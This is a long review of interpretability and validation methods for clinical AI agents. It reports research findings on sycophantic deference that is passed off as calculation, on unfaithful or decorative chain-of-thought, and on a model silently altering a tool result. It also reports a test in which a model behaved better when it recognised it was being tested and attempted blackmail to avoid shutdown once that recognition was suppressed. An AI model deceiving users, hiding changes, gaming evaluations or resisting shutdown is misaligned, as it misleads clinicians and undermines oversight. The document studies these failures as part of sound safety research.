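Supporters of internal explanations start from cases that depend on how much weight each finding deserves, where process review is weakest. Suppose a doctor tells an agent that a young woman's headache is probably a migraine and asks it to check. The agent retrieves a guideline's list of warning signs, searches her notes for each one, finds none and agrees. Any of three causes could leave this same trace. The absence of warning signs may have caused the model to agree. The model may have taken the doctor's suggestion as its answer and written the rest to fit. Or it may associate young women with migraine so strongly that a warning sign would have made no difference.

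If the headache is a migraine, the patient comes to no harm in any of these cases. But the doctor should learn more from the agreement in some of them than in others. It counts as evidence for migraine only if this ratio is above 1:

P(agent agrees | migraine) ÷ P(agent agrees | something more serious)

A model that defers to the doctor agrees whether the doctor is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of its agreement is 1. The search results may still be useful, but the agreement is worthless as a second opinion, and the doctor can't tell this from the trace.

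In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found that its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku deferred in this way on an arithmetic problem. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by five. The user said they had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The researchers found from its internals that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When they suppressed the internal representations of those numbers, the response moved away from 0.8. On a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model actually computed the root of 64.

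The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion, while in the square-root problem it still reached the correct answer. One objection to explaining the model's internals is that this test doesn't require access to them. A hospital could instead resubmit the headache case without the doctor's guess and compare the answers.

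Supporters reply that rerunning a case tests only the influences someone thinks to vary, and a patient's record may contain thousands of words. This is reasonable in principle, but the cosine example does not prove it, because Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

A single trace is even less useful for questions about groups of patients. A hospital may want to know whether a model gives less weight to chest pain in women. One woman's trace does not show what the model would have recommended for a man with the same record. The hospital could test the model on many pairs of records that differ only in the stated sex, but past operations, medications and other clinicians' wording can also indicate a patient's sex. An account of how the model represents sex, and what that representation affects, would cover all of these indicators at once.

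The methods for obtaining such an account range from scoring a model's inputs without opening it to following a computation through its layers.

### Feature attribution

SHAP and a similar method called LIME require the least access, since both need only a model's inputs and outputs, as Zhu and colleagues note. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. For input i out of n inputs, it is:

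φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when input i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

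Suppose two models predict the risk of serious bleeding for patients on a blood thinner, using only whether the patient has kidney disease and whether they take aspirin. An input missing from S takes its value from a reference patient who has neither risk factor. The numbers are invented.

| Risk factors present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Kidney disease only | 16% | 21% |
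| Aspirin only | 14% | 19% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

A patient has kidney disease and takes aspirin. In model A, kidney disease adds 6 points if it comes first (10 to 16) and 16 points if it comes after aspirin (14 to 30). With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half, so the Shapley value of kidney disease is 11. Aspirin adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 9. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the reference patient's, which here is 20 points.

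In model B, kidney disease adds 11 points and aspirin adds 9, regardless of order. Both models give the patient the same prediction and the same two scores, but their predictions without aspirin would differ. Model A's would fall to 16% because the two risks reinforce each other in that model, while model B's would fall only to 21%. A doctor deciding whether to stop the aspirin needs the prediction without it and cannot get that from the scores.

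Auditors can also average the size of each input's attribution score over many patients to see which inputs matter most, then compare the averages for men and women. They can score the words in a language model's prompt too, which might have drawn attention to "longstanding" in the referral letter of the woman with the swollen calf. For a long record, these scores would be estimates, because there are too many words to test every subset. Even exact scores would not describe the computation between the words and the answer.

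### Concept bottlenecks and two hybrid systems

Developers build a concept bottleneck model so that one step of that computation is visible. The model first predicts concepts that people understand, c = g(x), and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone, y = f(c). *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) applies this idea to radiology. If such a model predicts heart failure, a radiologist can see that it gave high scores to an enlarged heart and to fluid around the lungs. Portable X-ray machines tend to make the heart look larger than it is. If the image came from one, the radiologist can lower the enlarged-heart score and see whether the model still predicts heart failure.

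The explanation covers only the second step. The first step, g, is still a neural network, and the design does not show why it reported an enlarged heart. Developers also need large sets of images that experts have labelled with the concepts, and such sets are scarce. Many recent models therefore learn their concepts from data or generate them automatically, but these concepts may not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise.

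CBM-RAG, one of the two hybrids that Collaco and colleagues reviewed, uses a concept bottleneck model to interpret a chest X-ray and language-model agents to retrieve medical literature and write the report. Its concept scores, like the SHAP scores in ADAM-1, the other hybrid, do not explain what the language model does. Suppose the bottleneck model gives a high score to fluid around the lungs, and the report says that the fluid is probably left over from recent surgery and needs no treatment. The concept score explains how the system detected the fluid, but it does not explain the language model's statements about surgery and treatment, which are the ones a doctor would act on.

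The unexplained part may also affect accuracy. In *ADAM* (2025), the Alzheimer's system had a significantly higher average F1 score than XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and its results varied less. If the language-model agents contributed to that improvement, SHAP scores for the predictive component omit part of the reason for it.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

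To explain the language model itself, researchers have to examine its activations, which are the numbers that its layers compute while processing a particular text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers collect some texts in which a fact is true and others in which it is false, and record the activations at one layer as a vector h. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

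p = σ(w · h + b)

predicts whether the fact is true, where σ converts any number into a probability. For the headache agent, the fact might be that the doctor has already suggested a diagnosis. For an audit of bias, it might be the patient's ethnicity, and the auditors would run the probe on notes that never state it.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) lists this among the limits of probes. A model might encode a patient's likely ethnicity from a surname but not use it when recommending a drug. To test this, researchers can remove the direction w from the activations and see whether the recommendation changes. Each probe also detects only the concept it was trained for, so someone has to suspect a bias before they can look for it.

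Sparse autoencoders do not require researchers to choose the concepts in advance. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one typically serves several unrelated functions, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder instead describes the activations as a combination of entries from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

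Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is on the current text. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct h accurately while keeping almost all the a values at zero. They then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "kidney failure".

To investigate the hospital's question about chest pain, auditors could run matched records of men and women through the model and list the features whose activity differs most. They might find that a feature labelled "anxiety" is more active for the women, which would point to a possible bias that nobody had anticipated. The auditors would still have to suppress the feature and see whether the recommendations changed. They would also have to treat the label with caution, because it is someone's summary of a sample of texts.

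### Tracing a diagnosis through the network

Circuit tracing adds the connections between features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works in four stages:

1. Researchers train a replacement model that approximates the original. For Haiku, 30 million features took over the work of the neurons.
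2. They run a prompt through it, adding error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.
3. They work backwards from the output to draw a graph in which features are the nodes and arrows show how much one feature influences another. They remove minor nodes and group similar features by hand.
4. They test the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model and observing what changes.

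Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked the model which one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention.

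According to the graph, features for the pregnancy and the other findings activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed by far the most, followed by blood pressure. The findings also activated features for a rival diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disease. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of preeclampsia, including the two the model was most likely to name.

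The researchers tested this account by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The features for other symptoms of preeclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely question changed to one about reduced appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis in the graph.

The model also wrote a rationale after its answer, saying that the presentation strongly suggested preeclampsia. A reviewer with only the trace would have had to take this rationale on trust. The experiment showed that the model represented preeclampsia before it answered and that the answer depended on this representation. It also showed how heavily the model relied on the pregnancy, which the rationale did not mention. A clinician who knew about this reliance might want to check that the model takes gallbladder disease seriously enough in pregnant patients, since they get gallstones too.

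In another case, a man of 45 had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain. Its written rationale was that chest pain could indicate a heart attack or a related emergency. In the graph, the ankle swelling and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, as expected, but the features for a coronary emergency received only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was using the question to distinguish between the two diagnoses, and the rationale did not mention this uncertainty.

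The graphs also show that a model can use both sound inference and a shortcut to reach the same answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin, but a direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the answer. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which confirmed that the model was using the route through Texas. A model may likewise reach a diagnosis partly by weighing the findings and partly by association, and a reviewer would then need to know how much each contributed.

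Lindsey and colleagues present the medical cases, which use textbook symptoms, as a proof of concept, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also copies the attention patterns without explaining them, which limits what it can show about deference. The graph for the cosine problem shows how the model used the user's answer but not why it attended to that answer.

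### Reading words the model has not written

Drawing and interpreting a circuit for each answer takes a lot of work. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, introduced a quicker method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It converts the activations at almost any point in a text into a ranked list of words.

The method starts by measuring how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer, from which the model computes a score for each possible next word. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 texts, and within each text over the position t where the change occurs and every position t′ from there on:

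J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t

They then multiply the activations from a new text by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step. The result is a list of words that these activations tend to make more likely, either immediately or later on. Averaging over many texts filters out effects peculiar to one prompt. The lens does not require anyone to choose a concept beforehand, as a probe does, or to label the results, as a sparse autoencoder does.

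In one of their examples, a user writes that they have taken Tylenol (paracetamol) and that "all my pain is gone". The researchers applied the lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. When the dose was 1,000 mg, a standard amount, the top words included "safely" and "maximum". When it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". Before its training as an assistant, the same model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. If a medical agent failed to warn about an overdose, this kind of reading could help its developers find out whether the model had failed to detect the danger or had detected it and left it out of the reply.

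A ranked list would mean little if the model did not use the concepts on it, so the researchers tested this by intervention. They gave the model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" before the model answered 8. When they swapped the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on two larger models.

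A related experiment showed that a probe can pick up a lot that the model does not use. The researchers built probes for intermediate concepts such as "spider" and split each one into a part that J-lens words could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented the remainder from influencing the first part.

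The lens can also provide information about how an agent uses tools. In one safety test, a tool returned an incorrect value, and Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The word "secret" appeared in the lens immediately after the wrong value. A reviewer of a clinical agent could detect such a substitution by comparing the calculator's result in the trace with the number in the answer, and the lens might help the reviewer find the right entry. The lens is less reliable as evidence of intent. In the same test, "hiding" appeared before the tool returned anything, apparently because the instructions described tool calls as private.

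Another result suggests that testing a model's behaviour may not be enough. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it did not do so in any of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so it had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. The scenario is very different from a clinical case, and patient records may not make a model suspect a test, but a hospital that looks only at an agent's answers cannot check whether they do.

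The main weakness of the lens is that most of the model's processing bypasses the representations it reads. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these representations make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in them while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. They caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might escape the lens in the same way. A habit of discounting women's chest pain, learned from clinical notes, could be automatic in this way.

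The format of the results imposes further limits. The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and models split many disease names into several pieces. It also does not show how the concepts relate, so a list containing "penicillin" and "allergy" would not reveal whether the model represented the patient as allergic or as having tested negative for the allergy.

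### Models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions in medicine, even with explanations attached. In an influential 2019 paper, she recommended models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems. She reasoned that an explanation produced afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the black box in every case would be the same model. She also disputed the assumption that accurate models must be opaque. Simple models often perform about as well as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age and laboratory values.

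Hackstadt makes a similar case for clinical AI in *Beyond Explainability* (2026), a student essay on healthcare ethics. Hackstadt ranks rigorous validation first and interpretable design second, and would permit explanations of black boxes only in audits of overall behaviour, never to justify an individual prediction to a patient. One example in the essay is a sepsis prediction model made by Epic, a medical-records company. A 2021 investigation found that the model relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as orders for a diagnostic test. If the model had been a scoring system with a dozen visible items, a doctor could have spotted this by reading the list.

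Rudin's point about fidelity is strongest against explanations that approximate a black box with a simpler model, and has less force against a claim about one part of a mechanism. An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong about the influences it describes. The preeclampsia graph omits a great deal, and its replacement model is only an approximation, but the researchers tested the graph's central claim on the original model.

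The more practical reply to Rudin is that nobody has an interpretable substitute for a general language model. A scoring system can predict sepsis from twelve numbers, but it cannot read a referral letter, decide which records to search, or write a report. Hospitals use agents for these tasks, and the models that perform them well have billions of parameters.

Developers can still follow Rudin's advice for the parts of an agent that make a defined decision. The myeloma agent already leaves disease staging to fixed calculators, and a hospital's agent could similarly use an interpretable sepsis score. The language model would still have to read the notes and fill in the score's inputs. If a nurse wrote that a patient was "not himself today" and the model entered "no" for confusion, the score would be wrong even though its calculation was easy to follow. A reviewer who read the note could correct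 the entry, but finding out why the model had misread it would require looking inside the model.

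## The case for relying on validation instead of explanation

Some philosophers and clinical researchers think clinicians should decide whether to trust a system based on validation, and that neither kind of explanation can replace it. To learn how many patients a dosing agent's advice harms, a hospital has to test the agent's recommendations against correct answers and follow what happens to patients. It could read the trace of every recommendation and commission a study of the model's circuits without finding this out.

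Some kinds of validation provide stronger evidence than others. In internal validation, researchers test a system on cases from the same source as its development data. In external validation, they use cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital. In a prospective trial, they follow patients whose clinicians use the system and compare them with patients whose clinicians do not.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

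The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) discusses London's argument and agrees that doctors often cannot explain why an intervention works, and that this need not matter to their practice or their patients. London adds that doctors' judgement can be just as opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often goes beyond the trial evidence, and may be unable to say what prompted the adjustment.

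London also argues that convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. An agent's written rationale could mislead in the same way, since a recommendation can make physiological sense and still be bad for patients.

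London would therefore have developers treat an AI system much like a drug. They would name the specific decisions it is for, validate it on data from varied settings, and compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. None of the nine medical agents that Collaco and colleagues reviewed would meet this standard.

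London questions whether clinicians need explanations, while Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) question whether the available ones are good enough. Their paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describes failures of current techniques that can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, they recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

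Later work supports their criticism. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* (2022) reports an analysis of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a medical image that influenced a model. The researchers concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions. A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), still finds that explanations produced after the fact are unstable and have limited fidelity to the model.

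Defenders reply that an approximation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of clinicians who work with it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, quotes a comparison with the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still explains much of their behavior. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law breaks down, while doctors have no comparable guide to when a heat map does.

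This criticism concerns methods that approximate a model's computation. It largely does not apply to process explanations, because a log entry showing that the agent used a patient's weight from 14 months ago is not an approximation.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a good track record justifies trust. They begin with an objection to transparency. Suppose a black box, A, diagnoses melanoma, and a second algorithm, P, reports that A based the diagnosis on the mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor now has to trust that P describes A correctly. But P may be opaque too, so the doctor would still be trusting an algorithm without knowing how it works.

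This objection holds for explanations based on a second model that imitates the original. It is weaker when researchers have tested the explanation on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their preeclampsia graph.

Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism. On this view, clinicians are justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a given dose because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

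- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how its builders set it up
- its history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts in the field

They would add transparency as a fifth indicator, one that contributes to the case for reliability without settling it.

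A system's reliability also depends on where people use it. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Any single result belongs to many processes, which can have different success rates. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. For a dose from the hospital's agent, the relevant rate could be the agent's rate overall, its rate at this hospital, or its rate on records with no recent weight. A doctor deciding whether to trust the dose has to decide which rate applies.

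Even when a result is trustworthy, a doctor still has to decide what to do. In another of Durán and Jongsma's examples, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who accept the prediction could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics immediately for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing the result but not acting on it without further deliberation. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap in their commentary, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

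### How far the drug analogy holds

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) applies the comparison with drugs to current AI. It cites aspirin and statins as treatments that doctors adopted because trials showed a benefit, and it says that interpretable design appears to be impossible for language models. If so, trials would have to justify the use of these models.

But a drug is a much more stable thing to test than an AI agent. Every syringe of enoxaparin should contain the same substance that was tested in the trial. An agent chooses its searches and tools anew for each patient, and its vendor may replace the model.

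Suppose a hospital runs its agent on 300 past cases and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of such errors were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if the agent took five different routes through the records, with 60 cases each, the clean runs for any one route only rule out rates above about 5%. When the vendor changes the model, all 300 results are for an agent the hospital no longer uses.

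The analogy with drug trials can hold despite some of these problems. As London points out, doctors also give drugs to patients unlike those in the trials. A hospital can restrict its agent to a few tasks, keep the same version of the model, and rerun all 300 cases before accepting an update, which is far easier than repeating a drug trial. But the rerun only compares recommendations with reference answers, so it cannot show what would have happened to the patients.

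The trace can make these tests more informative. An agent that uses old weights will usually still recommend the right preventive dose of enoxaparin, since most patients are far from the threshold for kidney function. A test that scores only the dose might therefore need hundreds of cases to expose the fault, while one that also compares the weight in each calculator call with the chart could expose it in the first few.

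London uses a well-known example to discuss a further weakness of validation on past records. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the general population. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment protected them. But a hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

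London replies that the model was accurate for one question and the mistake would be to use it for another, so developers should validate it for the decision it will be used for. This is right, but someone has to notice that the questions differ, ideally before a trial exposes patients to the error. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score would have had a good chance of noticing.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case from intensive care, where a priest's visit strongly predicted death in one model. Such a model could do well on the hospital's old records and then predict poorly when visiting patterns changed.

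### The patient who is an exception

The strongest objection to relying on validation is that an agent's overall accuracy can be misleading for an individual patient. In an invented example, an agent is right for 98% of ordinary patients but only 58% of the one in twenty who have some unusual feature. Its overall accuracy is then 96% (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 58%). A doctor who knows that a patient has the unusual feature should trust the recommendation much less than 96% accuracy would warrant.

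Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that clinicians fail in their professional responsibility if they decline, without justification, to use a tool that has been shown to reduce errors. They also note that a tool can improve accuracy across a population and still leave the clinician to judge whether its output applies to a particular patient.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that doctors can make that judgement better if they can examine a system's reasons as they would a colleague's. In their main example, a doctor favours one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, finds that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the system had made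 a rare mistake and keep to her own plan. With a black box, she could only overrule a system that is usually more accurate than she is, or defer to it without knowing what was wrong with her own judgement. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control.

The benefit of clinical review depends on how well doctors choose when to disagree with the agent. Suppose an agent gives 950 correct recommendations and 50 wrong ones. If a doctor corrects 30 of the errors but overturns 20 correct recommendations, ten more patients get the right treatment than if she had always deferred. If she corrects the same 30 errors but overturns 40 of the 950 correct recommendations (only about 4%), ten fewer patients do. Trials are needed to determine whether explanations help doctors choose better.

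Lim and colleagues also think doctors can learn from a system. They cite a model that linked creatinine to outcomes in some patients with cardiac arrest. That finding led researchers to develop a new score for choosing whom to treat with a heart-lung machine.

This benefit is real but calls for caution, because a pattern that predicts an outcome may not cause it. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake prediction for causation. A doctor who concluded from the pneumonia model that asthma is protective would be dangerously wrong. Lim and colleagues are too generous about a system that recommends palliative care to a man partly because he plays badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active lifestyle and could prompt a useful conversation about what he values. Perhaps it could, but a doctor could invent an equally sensible story for almost any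 variable.

### Which explanation critical engagement needs

Lim and colleagues count an explanation as transparent only if it closely approximates how the system reached its result. They argue that good reasons are not enough for the doctor if those reasons did not produce the recommendation. If a doctor hired a brilliant rhetorician to justify all her decisions, the rhetorician could defend any decision equally well, so his defence of a particular one should not reassure the patient. A language model that writes a justification for whatever another system recommends is in the same position.

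Their argument applies directly to an agent's stated reasoning, which would meet this standard only if it were faithful. It also complicates their own suggestion that a second language model could translate technical explanations into everyday language for doctors, because someone would have to check that the translation had not added a persuasive reason missing from the original.

However, a process explanation is enough for some exceptions. Suppose an agent calculates a healthy creatinine clearance for a man who has spent four months in bed. Muscle produces creatinine, so if he has lost much of his muscle, his creatinine level can be low even when his kidneys work badly, and the formula will overestimate his clearance. A pharmacist who has met him can recognise the problem from the log, which shows the formula the agent used and its inputs.

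The ethnicity example could work the same way. If the agent had retrieved a study linking the patient's ethnicity to the disease, the doctor could read the study and change her plan, regardless of what caused the model's output.

The process explanation is not enough when the doctor needs to know how much weight to give the system's agreement or disagreement, as in the headache case. She would then need either a rerun without her own suggestion or evidence from inside the model. Lim and colleagues take no position on whether a useful black box can have an explanation that is both accurate and simple enough to understand.

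### Different requirements for different tasks

Many writers on the subject would require explanations in some cases but not others. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. Lim and colleagues say that transparency has to be weighed against accuracy and speed, and may matter less in an emergency. A study they cite found that each extra minute before an ambulance reached a child in cardiac arrest reduced the odds of survival to hospital discharge by 12%.

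Abgrall and colleagues suggest that the drawbacks of explanations may outweigh their benefits when a tool has little impact or proven performance. One of their examples is the Hypotension Prediction Index, which predicts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pulse wave in an artery. Its predictions have no straightforward physiological explanation, but it does one narrow task with one kind of data, so it is a good candidate for trust based on testing.

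*“Just” accuracy?* accepts much of London's argument but holds that fair procedure still requires explainability when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources. A patient who loses an intensive-care bed to someone else can reasonably ask why, and the system's average accuracy does not explain the decision. Members of the public seem to make a similar distinction. In a study that Abgrall and colleagues describe, people valued accuracy over explanation for medical tasks such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanation more in areas such as criminal justice, where fairness concerned them.

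Ankolekar (2026) argues in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that patients mostly need to know what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it performs poorly and what the alternatives are. An explanation of how the algorithm works would help them less. Validation can supply much of what they need, including where the system performs poorly.

For language-model tools, the requirement has to depend on the task, because one product may do several. Omeljančiuk and colleagues distinguish systems that read images, systems that estimate risk or propose treatments, and generative tools that transcribe and summarise consultations, and note that each gives the clinician something different to interpret. They still want traceability and explainability as general conditions for using AI in care. In a single run, an agent may summarise a patient's notes, estimate the risk of a clot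 and recommend a dose. The hospital could accept the risk estimate based on validation, but it would need the log to check the dose. If it later asked the same agent to rank patients for a bed, the evidence for those earlier uses would not be enough to justify the ranking.

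## Whether stated reasoning reports what produced the answer

A doctor who wants to know why an agent recommended something will usually start with the reasons it wrote. Researchers can test those reasons without examining the model's internals. They change part of the question or the reasoning, run the model again, and compare the new answer and text with the old ones. Three teams published such tests on medical questions in 2026. All three concluded that the text is often unreliable evidence of what drove the answer, though some of their results support only a weaker claim.

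### Three kinds of test

In the case of the woman with the swollen calf, the agent wrote that the swelling was probably chronic. Researchers could remove something the agent relied on, such as the word "longstanding" in the referral letter, and see whether it now recommends a scan. They could change a fact, for instance by making the calves the same size, and see whether the reasoning and recommendation change accordingly. Or they could add a hint, such as a colleague's remark that a scan is unnecessary, and see whether the agent follows the hint and mentions it.

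| Test | Result that counts against the reasoning | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a step or a cited finding | The answer stays the same | Other findings may have been enough without it |
| Edit the question | The reasoning ignores the new fact | The new fact may not have mattered, and reasoning that mentions it may still not affect the answer |
| Plant a hint | The answer switches to the hint, and the reasoning doesn't mention it | Influences that nobody thought to plant |

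Researchers can remove a step from a model's reasoning to test whether the answer depends on that text. They can also remove a finding from the question, which tests whether the answer depends on the evidence the text cites. These two removal tests are easy to confuse. Suppose a model settles on a diagnosis because of a calf measurement and only then writes that the measurement decided it. Deleting that sentence would not change the diagnosis, even though the sentence is true.

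### Editing the question

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three audits. It tested 14 models on four standard sets of multiple-choice medical questions, using 13 types of edit to the question and 17 to the model's reasoning.

One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, which affects people soon after they climb to high altitude. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different disease that affects people who have lived at high altitude for years. In its new reasoning, the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed treatment of the acute disease and chose acetazolamide again. That may still be the best of the four options, but a reader who relied on the reasoning would have read about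 the wrong disease.

To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues define a chain-decoupling rate:

CDR = P(the reasoning does not register the edit, and the answer does not change)

They calculated it for 10,615 edited questions. The edits changed the patient's age or sex, the severity, or whether a finding was present ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"). The calculation covers only the 11 open models because the researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial ones.

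| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not register it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The rate ranged from 26% to 96% across models. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, but more than half of its answers changed without any sign of the edit in its reasoning, so it was not more faithful than the others.

The 72.9% comes from software that searched for the new word, so a text that described "a longer disease course" without the word "chronic" would count as a miss. When a language model checked the same texts for meaning, the rate was 74.3%, so differences in wording don't explain the result. A harder problem is that a model may process the new fact but leave it out because it makes no difference.

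Two clinicians examined a sample of 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, and the case against the models rests on what their reasoning left out. The decoupling rate counts reasoning that discusses acute disease when the question says chronic, which is an error. It also counts reasoning that doesn't mention a change in the patient's age from 40 to 75 when age is irrelevant to the question, though a good doctor might not mention it either.

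The edits to the reasoning itself cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, or changed a number, and the model then continued from the altered text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. However, the models could still see the question, so they could solve it again. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong.

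Xu and colleagues also compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on nine open models. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, which they take as further evidence that the reasoning contributes little. But Llama-3.1-8B lost 12 points when it reasoned first and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost 11, so the reasoning must have influenced those models' answers.

They call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the final answer. They do not claim that such reasoning necessarily misdescribes what drove the answer. They also do not call it useless, since a reader may still be able to use it to check the answer.

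### Removing what the model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

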